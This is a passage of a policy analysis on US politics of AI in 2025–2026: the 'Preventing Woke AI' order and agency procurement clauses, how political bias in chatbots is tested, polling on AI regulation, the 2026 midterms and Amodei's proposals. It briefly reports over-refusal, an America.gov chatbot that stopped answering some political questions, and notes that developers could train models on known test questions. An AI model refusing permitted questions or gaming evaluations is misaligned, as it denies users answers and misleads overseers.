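Trump signed the executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It covers only the models that federal agencies buy and requires them to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

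That last exception gives vendors some flexibility. The order lets them meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as evaluations or the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Read literally, the exception would let a developer build a political judgment into a model if the developer disclosed it, although the same principle also calls for neutral tools.

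Trump gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to issue guidance. Its director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) on December 11, three weeks late. The guidance repeats the two principles but omits the words "such as DEI". It doesn't specify a test or a passing score.

Instead, every agency request for bids on an LLM must ask for the model's acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more reassurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can also ask about training, system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the vendor's own bias tests. Vought advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data if they can avoid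 it.

Agencies must make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, which allows them to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor has a reasonable period to fix the problem and must pay to remove the model if the contract is ended. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

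| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 23, 2025 | Trump signs the order |
| December 11, 2025 | OMB issues guidance, which applies to new purchases from then on |
| March 6, 2026 | The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, drafts a contract clause |
| March 11, 2026 | Deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies |
| May 8, 2026 | The Department of Energy issues its own clause |
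| June 17, 2026 | GSA revises its draft |
| October 19, 2026 | A much shorter GSA requirement becomes mandatory |
| October 20, 2026 | The Pentagon issues contract templates |
| December 11, 2027 | OMB's guidance expires unless its director extends it |

Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to add the requirements to those contracts only where practicable, ideally before extending them.

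### Who decides what counts as ideological

The case for the order is that a government shouldn't buy tools that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology, whatever private customers choose. Trump's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, and another that celebrated the achievements of other groups but refused to celebrate those of white people. People of any political view can recognise these as failures. The blind ratings strengthen the case, because Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in most models. An official who uses a slanted model to summarise public comments might bring that slant into government work without noticing.

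The main objection is that the government gets to define neutrality. All the order's examples of ideology come from the left, and its definition of DEI includes incorporating concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both with data, so a model that reported their findings accurately could follow the order's truth-seeking principle and still appear to break its neutrality principle. Brookings says the White House is pressing companies to adopt conservative beliefs under the guise of neutrality.

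Vought's guidance looked more even-handed because it left out DEI, but GSA's first draft of its AI procurement clause mentioned it again. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the draft named DEI as a dogma that AI systems must not favour, and let the government suspend a system until officials were satisfied.

Trump has also used "woke" in disputes unrelated to slanted answers. During the dispute over military use of Claude, he called Anthropic a radical-left, woke company and told agencies to stop using its technology, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. He later said he no longer considered the company a security threat.

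In a letter to GSA covered in the same report, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the draft hard to implement because its standards were vague and because language models produce probable answers, not guaranteed ones. It asked GSA to require commercially reasonable efforts. Palantir and Nvidia also had serious objections to the revised draft, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

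GSA largely gave way. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers, and that the ban on partisan or ideological judgments is gone. But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend its use at any time.

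Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could label content ideological as a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration could still interpret the clause to suit its agenda, though the shorter version gives it less opportunity. Both spoke to Will (2026) for *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

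Other agencies have kept stricter language. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that a model not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Trump's order forbids developers to build in a slant intentionally, whereas this clause covers any systematic slant, including one a model picked up by accident from its training data. Contractors must test for bias on question sets the government defines or approves, and recheck compliance every year. If they don't fix a problem in time, the department can withhold payment.

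The word "viewpoint" is especially broad. A model that correctly denies that vaccines cause autism disfavours a viewpoint. A sensible official would accept that answer because the clause also requires accuracy, but the clause contains no rule for cases where accuracy and neutrality conflict.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the Pentagon's templates is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to its purchases. Hegseth had separately ordered "benchmarks for model objectivity" within 90 days. A critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. Because the wording differs across agencies, the same model could meet one agency's requirement and fail another's.

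### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias. Both companies gave their models a fixed set of political prompts and had an AI model score the answers. OpenAI used 500 prompts and scored five kinds of bias. Anthropic tested for what it calls even-handedness and released materials for others to run the test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 gives results for even-handedness, presenting opposing perspectives, and refusals. Refusals need a separate score because a model could treat both sides equally by declining every political question, which would make it useless for those questions.

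Vought's guidance and the Energy Department's clause both mention testing with pairs of prompts. A tester might ask for an essay on each side of an issue, then check whether the two are equally good. The tester doesn't need to know which side is right. But a paired test would miss the slant of a model that writes two equally good essays on the minimum wage and still takes one side when somebody asks whether the wage should rise.

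In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall calls the companies' studies serious and accepts that automated scoring makes them easy to repeat at scale, but he objects to companies using their own models as judges for three reasons. A model may not detect a bias it shares. Models' scores often differ from Americans' judgments of the same text. And the public is unlikely to trust a company's assessment of itself, even if it is accurate. Brookings adds that OpenAI provided no way to reproduce its study and little detail on how it wrote the prompts.

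These objections have partial answers. Anthropic's published materials let an outsider substitute a different judge. OpenAI argues that political quizzes, the usual alternative, rarely resemble what people ask chatbots, and Brookings accepts the criticism even though it used quizzes itself. Companies also need to retest whenever they change a model, and recruiting thousands of people each time would be slow and expensive.

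LLM judges seem to systematically rate neutral text as left-leaning, which is not the mistake a critic of left-leaning AI might expect. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), three LLM judges scored sample responses from −100 (fully right-wing) to +100 (fully left-wing). On average, they gave a left-wing response +50, a right-wing one −62 and a deliberately balanced one +15.5. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 26 models labeled about 1,000 news articles and often called neutral ones left-leaning.

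Judges like these would make a balanced assistant look more left-wing than it is. This supports Hall's point that models are unreliable stand-ins for people, but not the suspicion that models overlook left-wing slant. The evidence is thin, since Khetan and Khetan used only one balanced response and Sakhawat and colleagues relied on media-rating services for their reference labels. Neither study resolves Hall's objection about public trust, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate judge if it belonged to the company being judged.

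### Why tests of Grok disagree

Grok shows how much a political verdict depends on the test. The table compares four results.

| Test | Version of Grok | Questions | Who or what scored the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind ratings, second run | Available by late summer 2025 | Open questions on disputed issues | Members of the public | Furthest left of the major models |
| Brookings, Political Compass | 2025 | 62 statements with fixed answers | The quiz's formula | Well to the right of its earlier position |
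| Brookings, Pew's political quiz | 2025 | 16 questions with fixed answers | The quiz's formula | "Establishment liberal" |
| Forum AI, political tone | Grok 4.3, May 2026 | Questions from users and experts, with web search | A Claude-based judge applying experts' rules | Failed answers leaned right about four times as often as left |

Some of these results are compatible. Brookings compared Grok's Political Compass score with one from a 2024 analysis, and a model's score can move far to the right without ending up right of center.

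The choice of questions can change the result even when everything else stays nearly the same. Brookings gave both quizzes to the same chatbots, asking each question in a new chat, repeating it three times, using the most frequent answer and pressing up to five times if the chatbot refused. Only the Political Compass showed Grok's move to the right. Both quizzes do detect a strong, deliberate slant, as they placed Arya, a chatbot from the conservative platform Gab, at the far right. But they may not measure what they are labeled as measuring. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models' scores on the Political Compass's social axis, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, were almost unrelated to their attitudes to authority on another quiz (a correlation of 0.05) and much more closely related to cultural progressivism (−0.64).

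Grok also varies more from topic to topic than other models. Khetan and Khetan tested eight models on 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work. Grok was the only model whose average leaned right (−7.8, where negative scores are right of zero), but its scores had a standard deviation of 31, the widest of the eight. The average could easily differ from zero by chance. On five similar scenarios chosen at random, Grok would come out on the left about 29% of the time. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), which covers 107 Swedish political issues, Grok stood apart mainly on migration, crime and gender. A test with many questions on those subjects would make Grok look more unusual than one about taxes and schools.

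The form of the answer matters too. In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Both models often picked candidates who were unlikely to win. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

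These figures are strong evidence of which way each model leans but weak evidence of how far. A model that found one party's candidate only slightly preferable in every race would still choose that party 100% of the time. The same model might give an almost balanced answer if the user let it discuss both candidates. OpenAI objected that the researchers used its developer interface, and that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

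Grok also changed between tests. The New York Times compared Grok's May and July 2025 versions, and Brookings reports that answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. When an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version answered low fertility instead.

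Forum AI tested Grok 4.3 most of a year after the second run of blind ratings, so a real shift to the right could explain much of the difference. Convovo's result also suggests such a shift. But The Washington Post's 2026 test still found that Grok leaned left, so a change of version is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

To separate the three influences, researchers could put both the blind-rating questions and Forum AI's to an older and a newer Grok, then have both the public and an LLM judge score every answer, giving eight combinations of model, question set and judge. A cheaper first step would be to show the public the Grok answers that Forum AI has already collected. If Republicans and Democrats both saw a right-wing slant in them, the choice of judge could not be the main reason for the disagreement.

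### How much the judge matters

An audit of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by Grok, shows how much the choice of model as judge can affect a result. xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four models rated every article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor". The table shows how often each model chose the neutral midpoint.

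| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 |

All four judges, including the model that wrote Grokipedia, found Wikipedia more neutral than Grokipedia, but they disagreed widely about how many articles were neutral. Replacing Claude with DeepSeek as the judge raises the share of Grokipedia articles rated neutral by 69 percentage points, several times the largest difference between the encyclopedias.

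The choice of judge would matter a great deal for a government contract. Suppose an agency required 80% of articles to be neutral. Wikipedia would pass with Mistral or DeepSeek as the judge and fail with Claude or Grok, while Grokipedia would pass only with DeepSeek. A ranking is much more reliable than a pass mark, although the size of the lead still depends on the judge.

The audit is also relevant to Forum AI's verdict on Grok, because Forum AI used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge political tone too. In the audit, that model was the strictest judge and found the biggest gap between Grok's writing and the alternative. Forum AI's flowchart may have made the model less strict, since the model passed 70% of Grok's answers. A different judge might still have found a smaller right-wing lean, but a complete reversal is less likely because the judges in the audit agreed on the direction.

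Grok's ratings offer some reassurance about self-grading, because Grok did not rank its own encyclopedia first, as a judge unable to detect its own faults might have. But its ratings showed the smallest gap between the two encyclopedias of any of the four judges, so a company using Grok to grade itself could honestly report that the two were almost equally neutral.

Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality, whom Wikipedia favoured. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

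No human readers checked these ratings, so the four models could share a mistake. The researchers also based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy. When they removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so it probably doesn't explain Wikipedia's lead. The audit also didn't measure accuracy, and an article about a corrupt minister may sound biased against the minister but be entirely fair.

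### Tests that both parties might accept

Divided trust does the least damage to tests whose answers people can check for themselves. If a tester reports that an assistant gave the wrong date for a primary election or cited an article that doesn't exist, a sceptic can check the date or search for the article. A sceptic who objects to the choice of questions can write different ones, as Just Facts did.

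Questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty have no correct answer against which to check a model's response, so testers need other ways to measure neutrality. They can measure whether readers notice a slant, whether the model treats paired requests equally, or whether people on both sides approve of an answer. Each measure rests on a different idea of neutrality, so an agency that writes one into a contract is choosing one idea over the others.

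Disputed facts are the hardest case, because treating both sides equally can make an answer false. The America.gov chatbot stopped answering some political questions, which is hard to reconcile with a principle that calls for truthful answers to factual questions, even if it looked neutral. A fair test would score answers to factual questions for accuracy and judge balance only on questions about values. Someone would then have to sort the questions, and Hall considers it enormously difficult to decide when evidence is settled. He wants developers to document when their models assert a fact and when they default to neutrality.

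A panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats could do the sorting and the rating, but its voting rule would matter as much as its membership. If the panel averaged its scores, members of one party could change the result by giving extreme ratings. It could instead count an answer as slanted only when most members of each party saw a slant in the same direction. This rule, which is close to how Community Notes works, would prevent either party from condemning a model alone, but a slant that only one party noticed would always pass.

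Even a successful American panel would set an American standard. Chalmers University of Technology found that five of the six models it tested were usually near the center of Swedish politics, whereas Americans in another study saw most major models as left-leaning. The studies used different texts, but the same answer could plausibly be considered centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States.

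Publishing the method would help more than balancing the panel, because people who distrust the panel could check its work. But a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them well, and Musk's overnight correction shows how quickly a developer can change a single answer. Testers could keep the questions secret until the test was over, then release them with every answer and score. Outside teams could rescore the same answers with other models or with human readers. For the encyclopedias, reporting that Wikipedia led under all four judges, by 4 to 20 points, would be more useful than reporting any one judge's score.

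Federal testing falls well short of this. Under the Energy Department's clause, contractors give the government summaries of their test results when it asks, but neither the contractors nor the government has to publish the results. A Democrat can't check whether Trump's officials rejected a model fairly, and a Republican would have the same problem under a Democratic president.

So far, partisan differences in trust seem less damaging to a shared standard than the dispute over "woke AI" would suggest. Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed on which way models leaned, and people on opposite sides of an issue approved of balanced answers almost equally. GSA retreated after vendors and civil liberties groups complained that its rules were vague and open to abuse, which is not a partisan argument. The more serious obstacle is who would control the test. Companies have a commercial reason to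 pass their own models, and agencies answer to a president who has already called one of the vendors woke.

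## Party politics and public support for AI regulation

Most Republicans and most Democrats still want the government to regulate AI, though few in either party have much faith in the politicians who would write and enforce the rules. Distrust also makes it easy for politicians to reject a safety proposal because of who made it, as happened to Anthropic's proposal in late 2026.

### Support for rules in both parties

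*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24–28, 2026. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both parties said "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

Republicans and Democrats agreed more closely on what the government should do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The shares were similar in both parties. The parties differed more over the environment, which mattered more to Democrats, and over economic growth and competition with China, which mattered more to Republicans.

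Most Trump voters also want rules for AI. In the May 2026 POLITICO Poll, about three in four of his 2024 voters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies, while 13% wanted the government to stay out and let the market decide. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that 64% of likely voters supported regulation in September, while 26% preferred the free market. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation.

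These questions make it easy to favour regulation, because none of them attaches a drawback to it. The POLITICO figure counts as supporters both people who want broad principles and people who want the government to license every powerful model, and they might vote differently on an actual bill. But the parties are still strikingly close, given that Trump opposes slowing AI down. If Republicans took their views on AI from him, far more of them should have chosen innovation. Many seem not to have formed a view of his policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure.

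Many people want rules for AI but don't trust those who would enforce them. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while about 80% rated human control as highly important. Even if the other 20% all trusted neither party, they would make up only about half of that 39%. So at least about half of those who trust neither party still want the government to make human control a priority. After Trump returned to office, the parties switched places on which had more confidence in the government as a regulator, but no poll here suggests that either party has lost its majority for rules.

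### Which party voters trust on AI

In four polls from September and early October 2026, pollsters asked which party would handle AI better, with conflicting results about which party led. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans led by 2 points in a New York Times/Siena poll, within its margin of error. Two weeks later, Democrats led by 13 points in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Democrats also had a clear lead in polling by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned project.

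| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic lead, in points | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published September 15 | 40% | 42% | −2 | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published September 29 | 42% | 29% | +13 | 13% volunteered "no difference", 16% gave no opinion |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 23% | 21% | +2 | 39% neither, nearly 20% both equally |
| Navigator Research, October 1–5 | 32% | 23% | +9 | 44% neither or unsure |

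The share of people who pick a party depends largely on the answers a poll offers. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when a voter volunteered it, and 71% chose a party. The New York Times/Siena question probably didn't offer that option either, since 82% chose a party. AP-NORC let people say "neither" or "both equally", and only 44% chose a party. A headline that Republicans lead on AI therefore partly reflects voters who would have preferred not to choose.

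However, a "neither" option doesn't explain which party leads. The Democratic lead differs by 15 points between the New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls, in which the largest shares picked a party, and by less between the two polls in which "neither" was a common answer. If the Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls each had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points before weighting, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Some voters may have changed their minds during those two weeks of heavy AI news, or the pollsters may have reached different kinds of people.

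Navigator asked about "Trump and Republicans", whereas the other three named only the party. There is little sign that this wording lowered support for Republicans, who got 23% from Navigator and 21% from AP-NORC, even though only about a third of the public approves of Trump's handling of AI. Navigator's political alignment cannot explain the whole Democratic lead either, because Rasmussen, whose polls have tended to favour Republicans, also reports that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI.

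The polls consistently show that neither party is widely seen as better at handling AI. In Navigator's survey, 44% answered "neither" or "unsure" on AI, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. According to Ortutay and Sanders, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each party chose neither.

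Voters can steer AI policy through elections only if they can tell what each party would do. Rothschild describes Trump as wholly in favor of moving fast on AI, other Republicans as more nuanced, and Democrats as lacking a unified plan. A voter who wanted mandatory testing of powerful models in 2026 had no simple way to vote for it. This weakens democratic control, but it has little to do with partisan sorting.

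### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them, with a few races undecided. It describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties raised the same worries about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

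Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the result. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that it did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. This seems to support the second view, though voters can call something a major factor and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway. The question also combined AI with data centres, so some of the 56% may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

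The clearest result came from local votes on data centres. Gage reports that 40 of 41 measures, across ten states, went against the industry. A ballot measure has no party label, and people can vote for one without trusting any politician to carry out a wider policy.

Campaign groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, by Gage's count. Groups that wanted more safety rules or opposed the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million of that, and groups that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million. The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, argues that regulation entrenches established companies and helps China, and wants a single federal law to override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave another $25 million. It lost the only competitive race it entered, in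 South Carolina, according to Hashim. All 11 candidates targeted by two populist groups also lost.

Those records are weaker evidence of the money's influence than they appear to be, because Democrats won almost everywhere that year, and any group that mainly opposed Republicans would have done well regardless of its advertisements. The records may still matter, because politicians draw lessons from election results without testing what caused them. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less than before.

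Hashim also expects a strong federal AI law in the first months of 2027. It would go beyond the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, by requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that voters backed guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

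With 55 Senate seats, Democrats would still need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, or about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect them to split because many different kinds of Democrat won.

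Democrats can open investigations without Republican votes. On election night, Robert Garcia, who is in line to chair the main House oversight committee, issued a statement that read only "Lawyer up." Morrison Foerster, in *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), expects AI and data centres to feature prominently in inquiries but cautions that subpoenas are hard to enforce. WilmerHale expects Congress to examine how companies test their models before release, exports of AI chips, the military's use of AI and companies' donations to Trump's White House ballroom. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, are collecting lawmakers' statements of what they plan. In one, the Democrats' House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promises to investigate both Nvidia and "corrupt abuse of power" at the Commerce Department.

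A hearing that covers both model testing and Trump's ballroom would give Republicans a ready reason to ignore its findings on model testing, even though those findings could well be sound.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They are mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. The speed limits would include a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases, but he rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling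 us plainly*, note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day.

David Sacks, a White House adviser and venture capitalist, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which rules meant to control an industry end up serving its leading companies (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026, summarising an Axios column). He had made related arguments in September, when he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new interest in reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

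The economic case for suspicion is reasonable. Safety rules often carry fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. A $20 million audit (an invented figure) would take 0.2% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion a year and 20% at one earning $100 million. Anthropic also has a lead to protect. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at a radical pace.

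Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking favorable rules would more likely ask for the opposite on each point. The waiting period doesn't obviously protect a leader either. If one company reaches a given level of capability three months before its rival, and each must then wait three months, the first resumes in month three and the second in month six, so the lead is unchanged. If the rule caught only the leader, its rival would catch up.

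Sacks's question about permission also has an answer, though a partial one. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind the others, which is the "race to the bottom" that Amodei described in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). That explains why a company might want a law before it accepts a long delay, but not why it would wait for one before adopting less burdensome measures, some of which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

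Distrust of AI companies that call for regulation extends well beyond the administration. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, reports that Amodei's call met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. These critics share Sacks's suspicion of the companies, but Sacks treats their interest in regulation as a reason to doubt the need for it, while Noah treats it as a reason for someone else to write the rules.

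Anyone can question an opponent's motives. Irwin and colleagues report that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group, include executives at Sacks's venture capital firm. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future while his company's leaders were asking for limits. Facts like these are good reasons to read a proposal closely, but they can't show whether a 60-day wait would make AI safer.

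Despite the public quarrel, Amodei and the administration also agree on some points. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's own agreement on AI, advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration evidently could accept part of his proposal while one of its advisers attacked him. Most voters know too little about Amodei to have taken sides. In Navigator's October survey, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with him, so an accusation of capture could be the first thing many of them hear about him.

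### What a party label can do to a policy

If partisans judge AI rules by who proposes them, today's agreement could disappear once a bill has a sponsor. The best-known experiments on this effect concern other policies. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare programme. When the programme had no party label, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party backed it, they followed their party, even if the programme contradicted their usual views. The political scientist John Bullock found a weaker effect in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). Party cues influenced participants, but when they read a good deal about what a policy would do, its content usually influenced them at least as much.

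Party cues should be powerful on a new and technical subject like AI, because people have few settled opinions about it. But many people can't yet say which party they agree with on AI, so a party label may be less informative than it was on welfare, which people had associated with one party or the other for decades. Polls on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggest that naming a political figure can widen the partisan gap, which was far larger when pollsters named Hegseth than when they asked about a principle.

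The FRONTIER Act would allow an unusually clean test of whether party labels affect support, because it has a sponsor from each party. Researchers could truthfully describe it to some participants as a Republican's bill, to others as a Democrat's, to a third group as both and to a fourth as neither. They could also show participants a summary of Amodei's plan, naming Anthropic to only half of them. If naming the company reduced support in both parties, the problem would be distrust of AI companies, whereas a drop in only one party would mean the problem was partisanship.

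### Whether distrust destabilises oversight or sustains it

One pessimistic view is that partisan sorting makes oversight swing with elections and lets each side dismiss findings it dislikes. The history of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration founded to test advanced models, provides some support for this. The institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, without the word "safety". WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how its mission, staff and independence have changed as well.

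But policy has also swung between elections. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in June 2026, executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. By September, Trump was resisting calls to slow AI down, and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the industry's warnings as running into political intransigence. At his AI summit that autumn, Trump argued that companies should "self-regulate", but his administration's accord afterward endorsed outside evaluators. Reliance on executive action, rather than a change of party, can explain these shifts within a single presidency, because a president can reverse an order or an informal demand much more easily than a law.

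Evidence that ordinary voters dismiss warnings along party lines is weaker. Republicans' net view of AI (the share favourable minus the share unfavourable) recovered from −1 in Navigator's September survey, amid the warnings from AI companies, to +15 in early October, weeks after the summit. Over the same period, the net view of the public as a whole rose from −9 to +1. If Republicans made up between a third and two-fifths of the sample, everyone else must have become more favourable too, by 6 or 7 points. Republicans may have been following their leader, but fading headlines would explain the rise in both groups.

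A more hopeful view is that distrust of AI crosses party lines and so sustains demand for oversight. The votes on data centres fit this view well, as does the alliance that Janssen (2026) describes in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, where the backlash against AI unites the left-wing senator with Trump's former strategist. In a July survey of people in competitive congressional districts, 65% viewed AI companies unfavourably, according to *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (Navigator Research, 2026). Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials have noticed, and see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability".

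People can want AI oversight without agreeing on how to do it. In the same July survey, 65% of respondents agreed with a strongly worded statement that AI chief executives belong to a corrupt elite who use their money to manipulate politics. Someone who believes that has equally good reason to want regulation and to distrust any bill the companies support. Since Congress usually consults an industry before regulating it, widespread distrust could keep AI on the agenda for years and still cause each compromise to fail.

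Up to December 2026, the hopeful view described public opinion better, while the pessimistic view described the agencies better. Majorities in both parties wanted rules even though the president resisted them, so they were not simply following their leaders. That demand had not yet produced a federal law because the president and Congress were reluctant, not because the public was evenly divided. The hopeful view will face a harder test if Democrats pass a law over Republican objections, because AI regulation would then be one party's policy for the first time.

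### What embedded evaluators can do about trust

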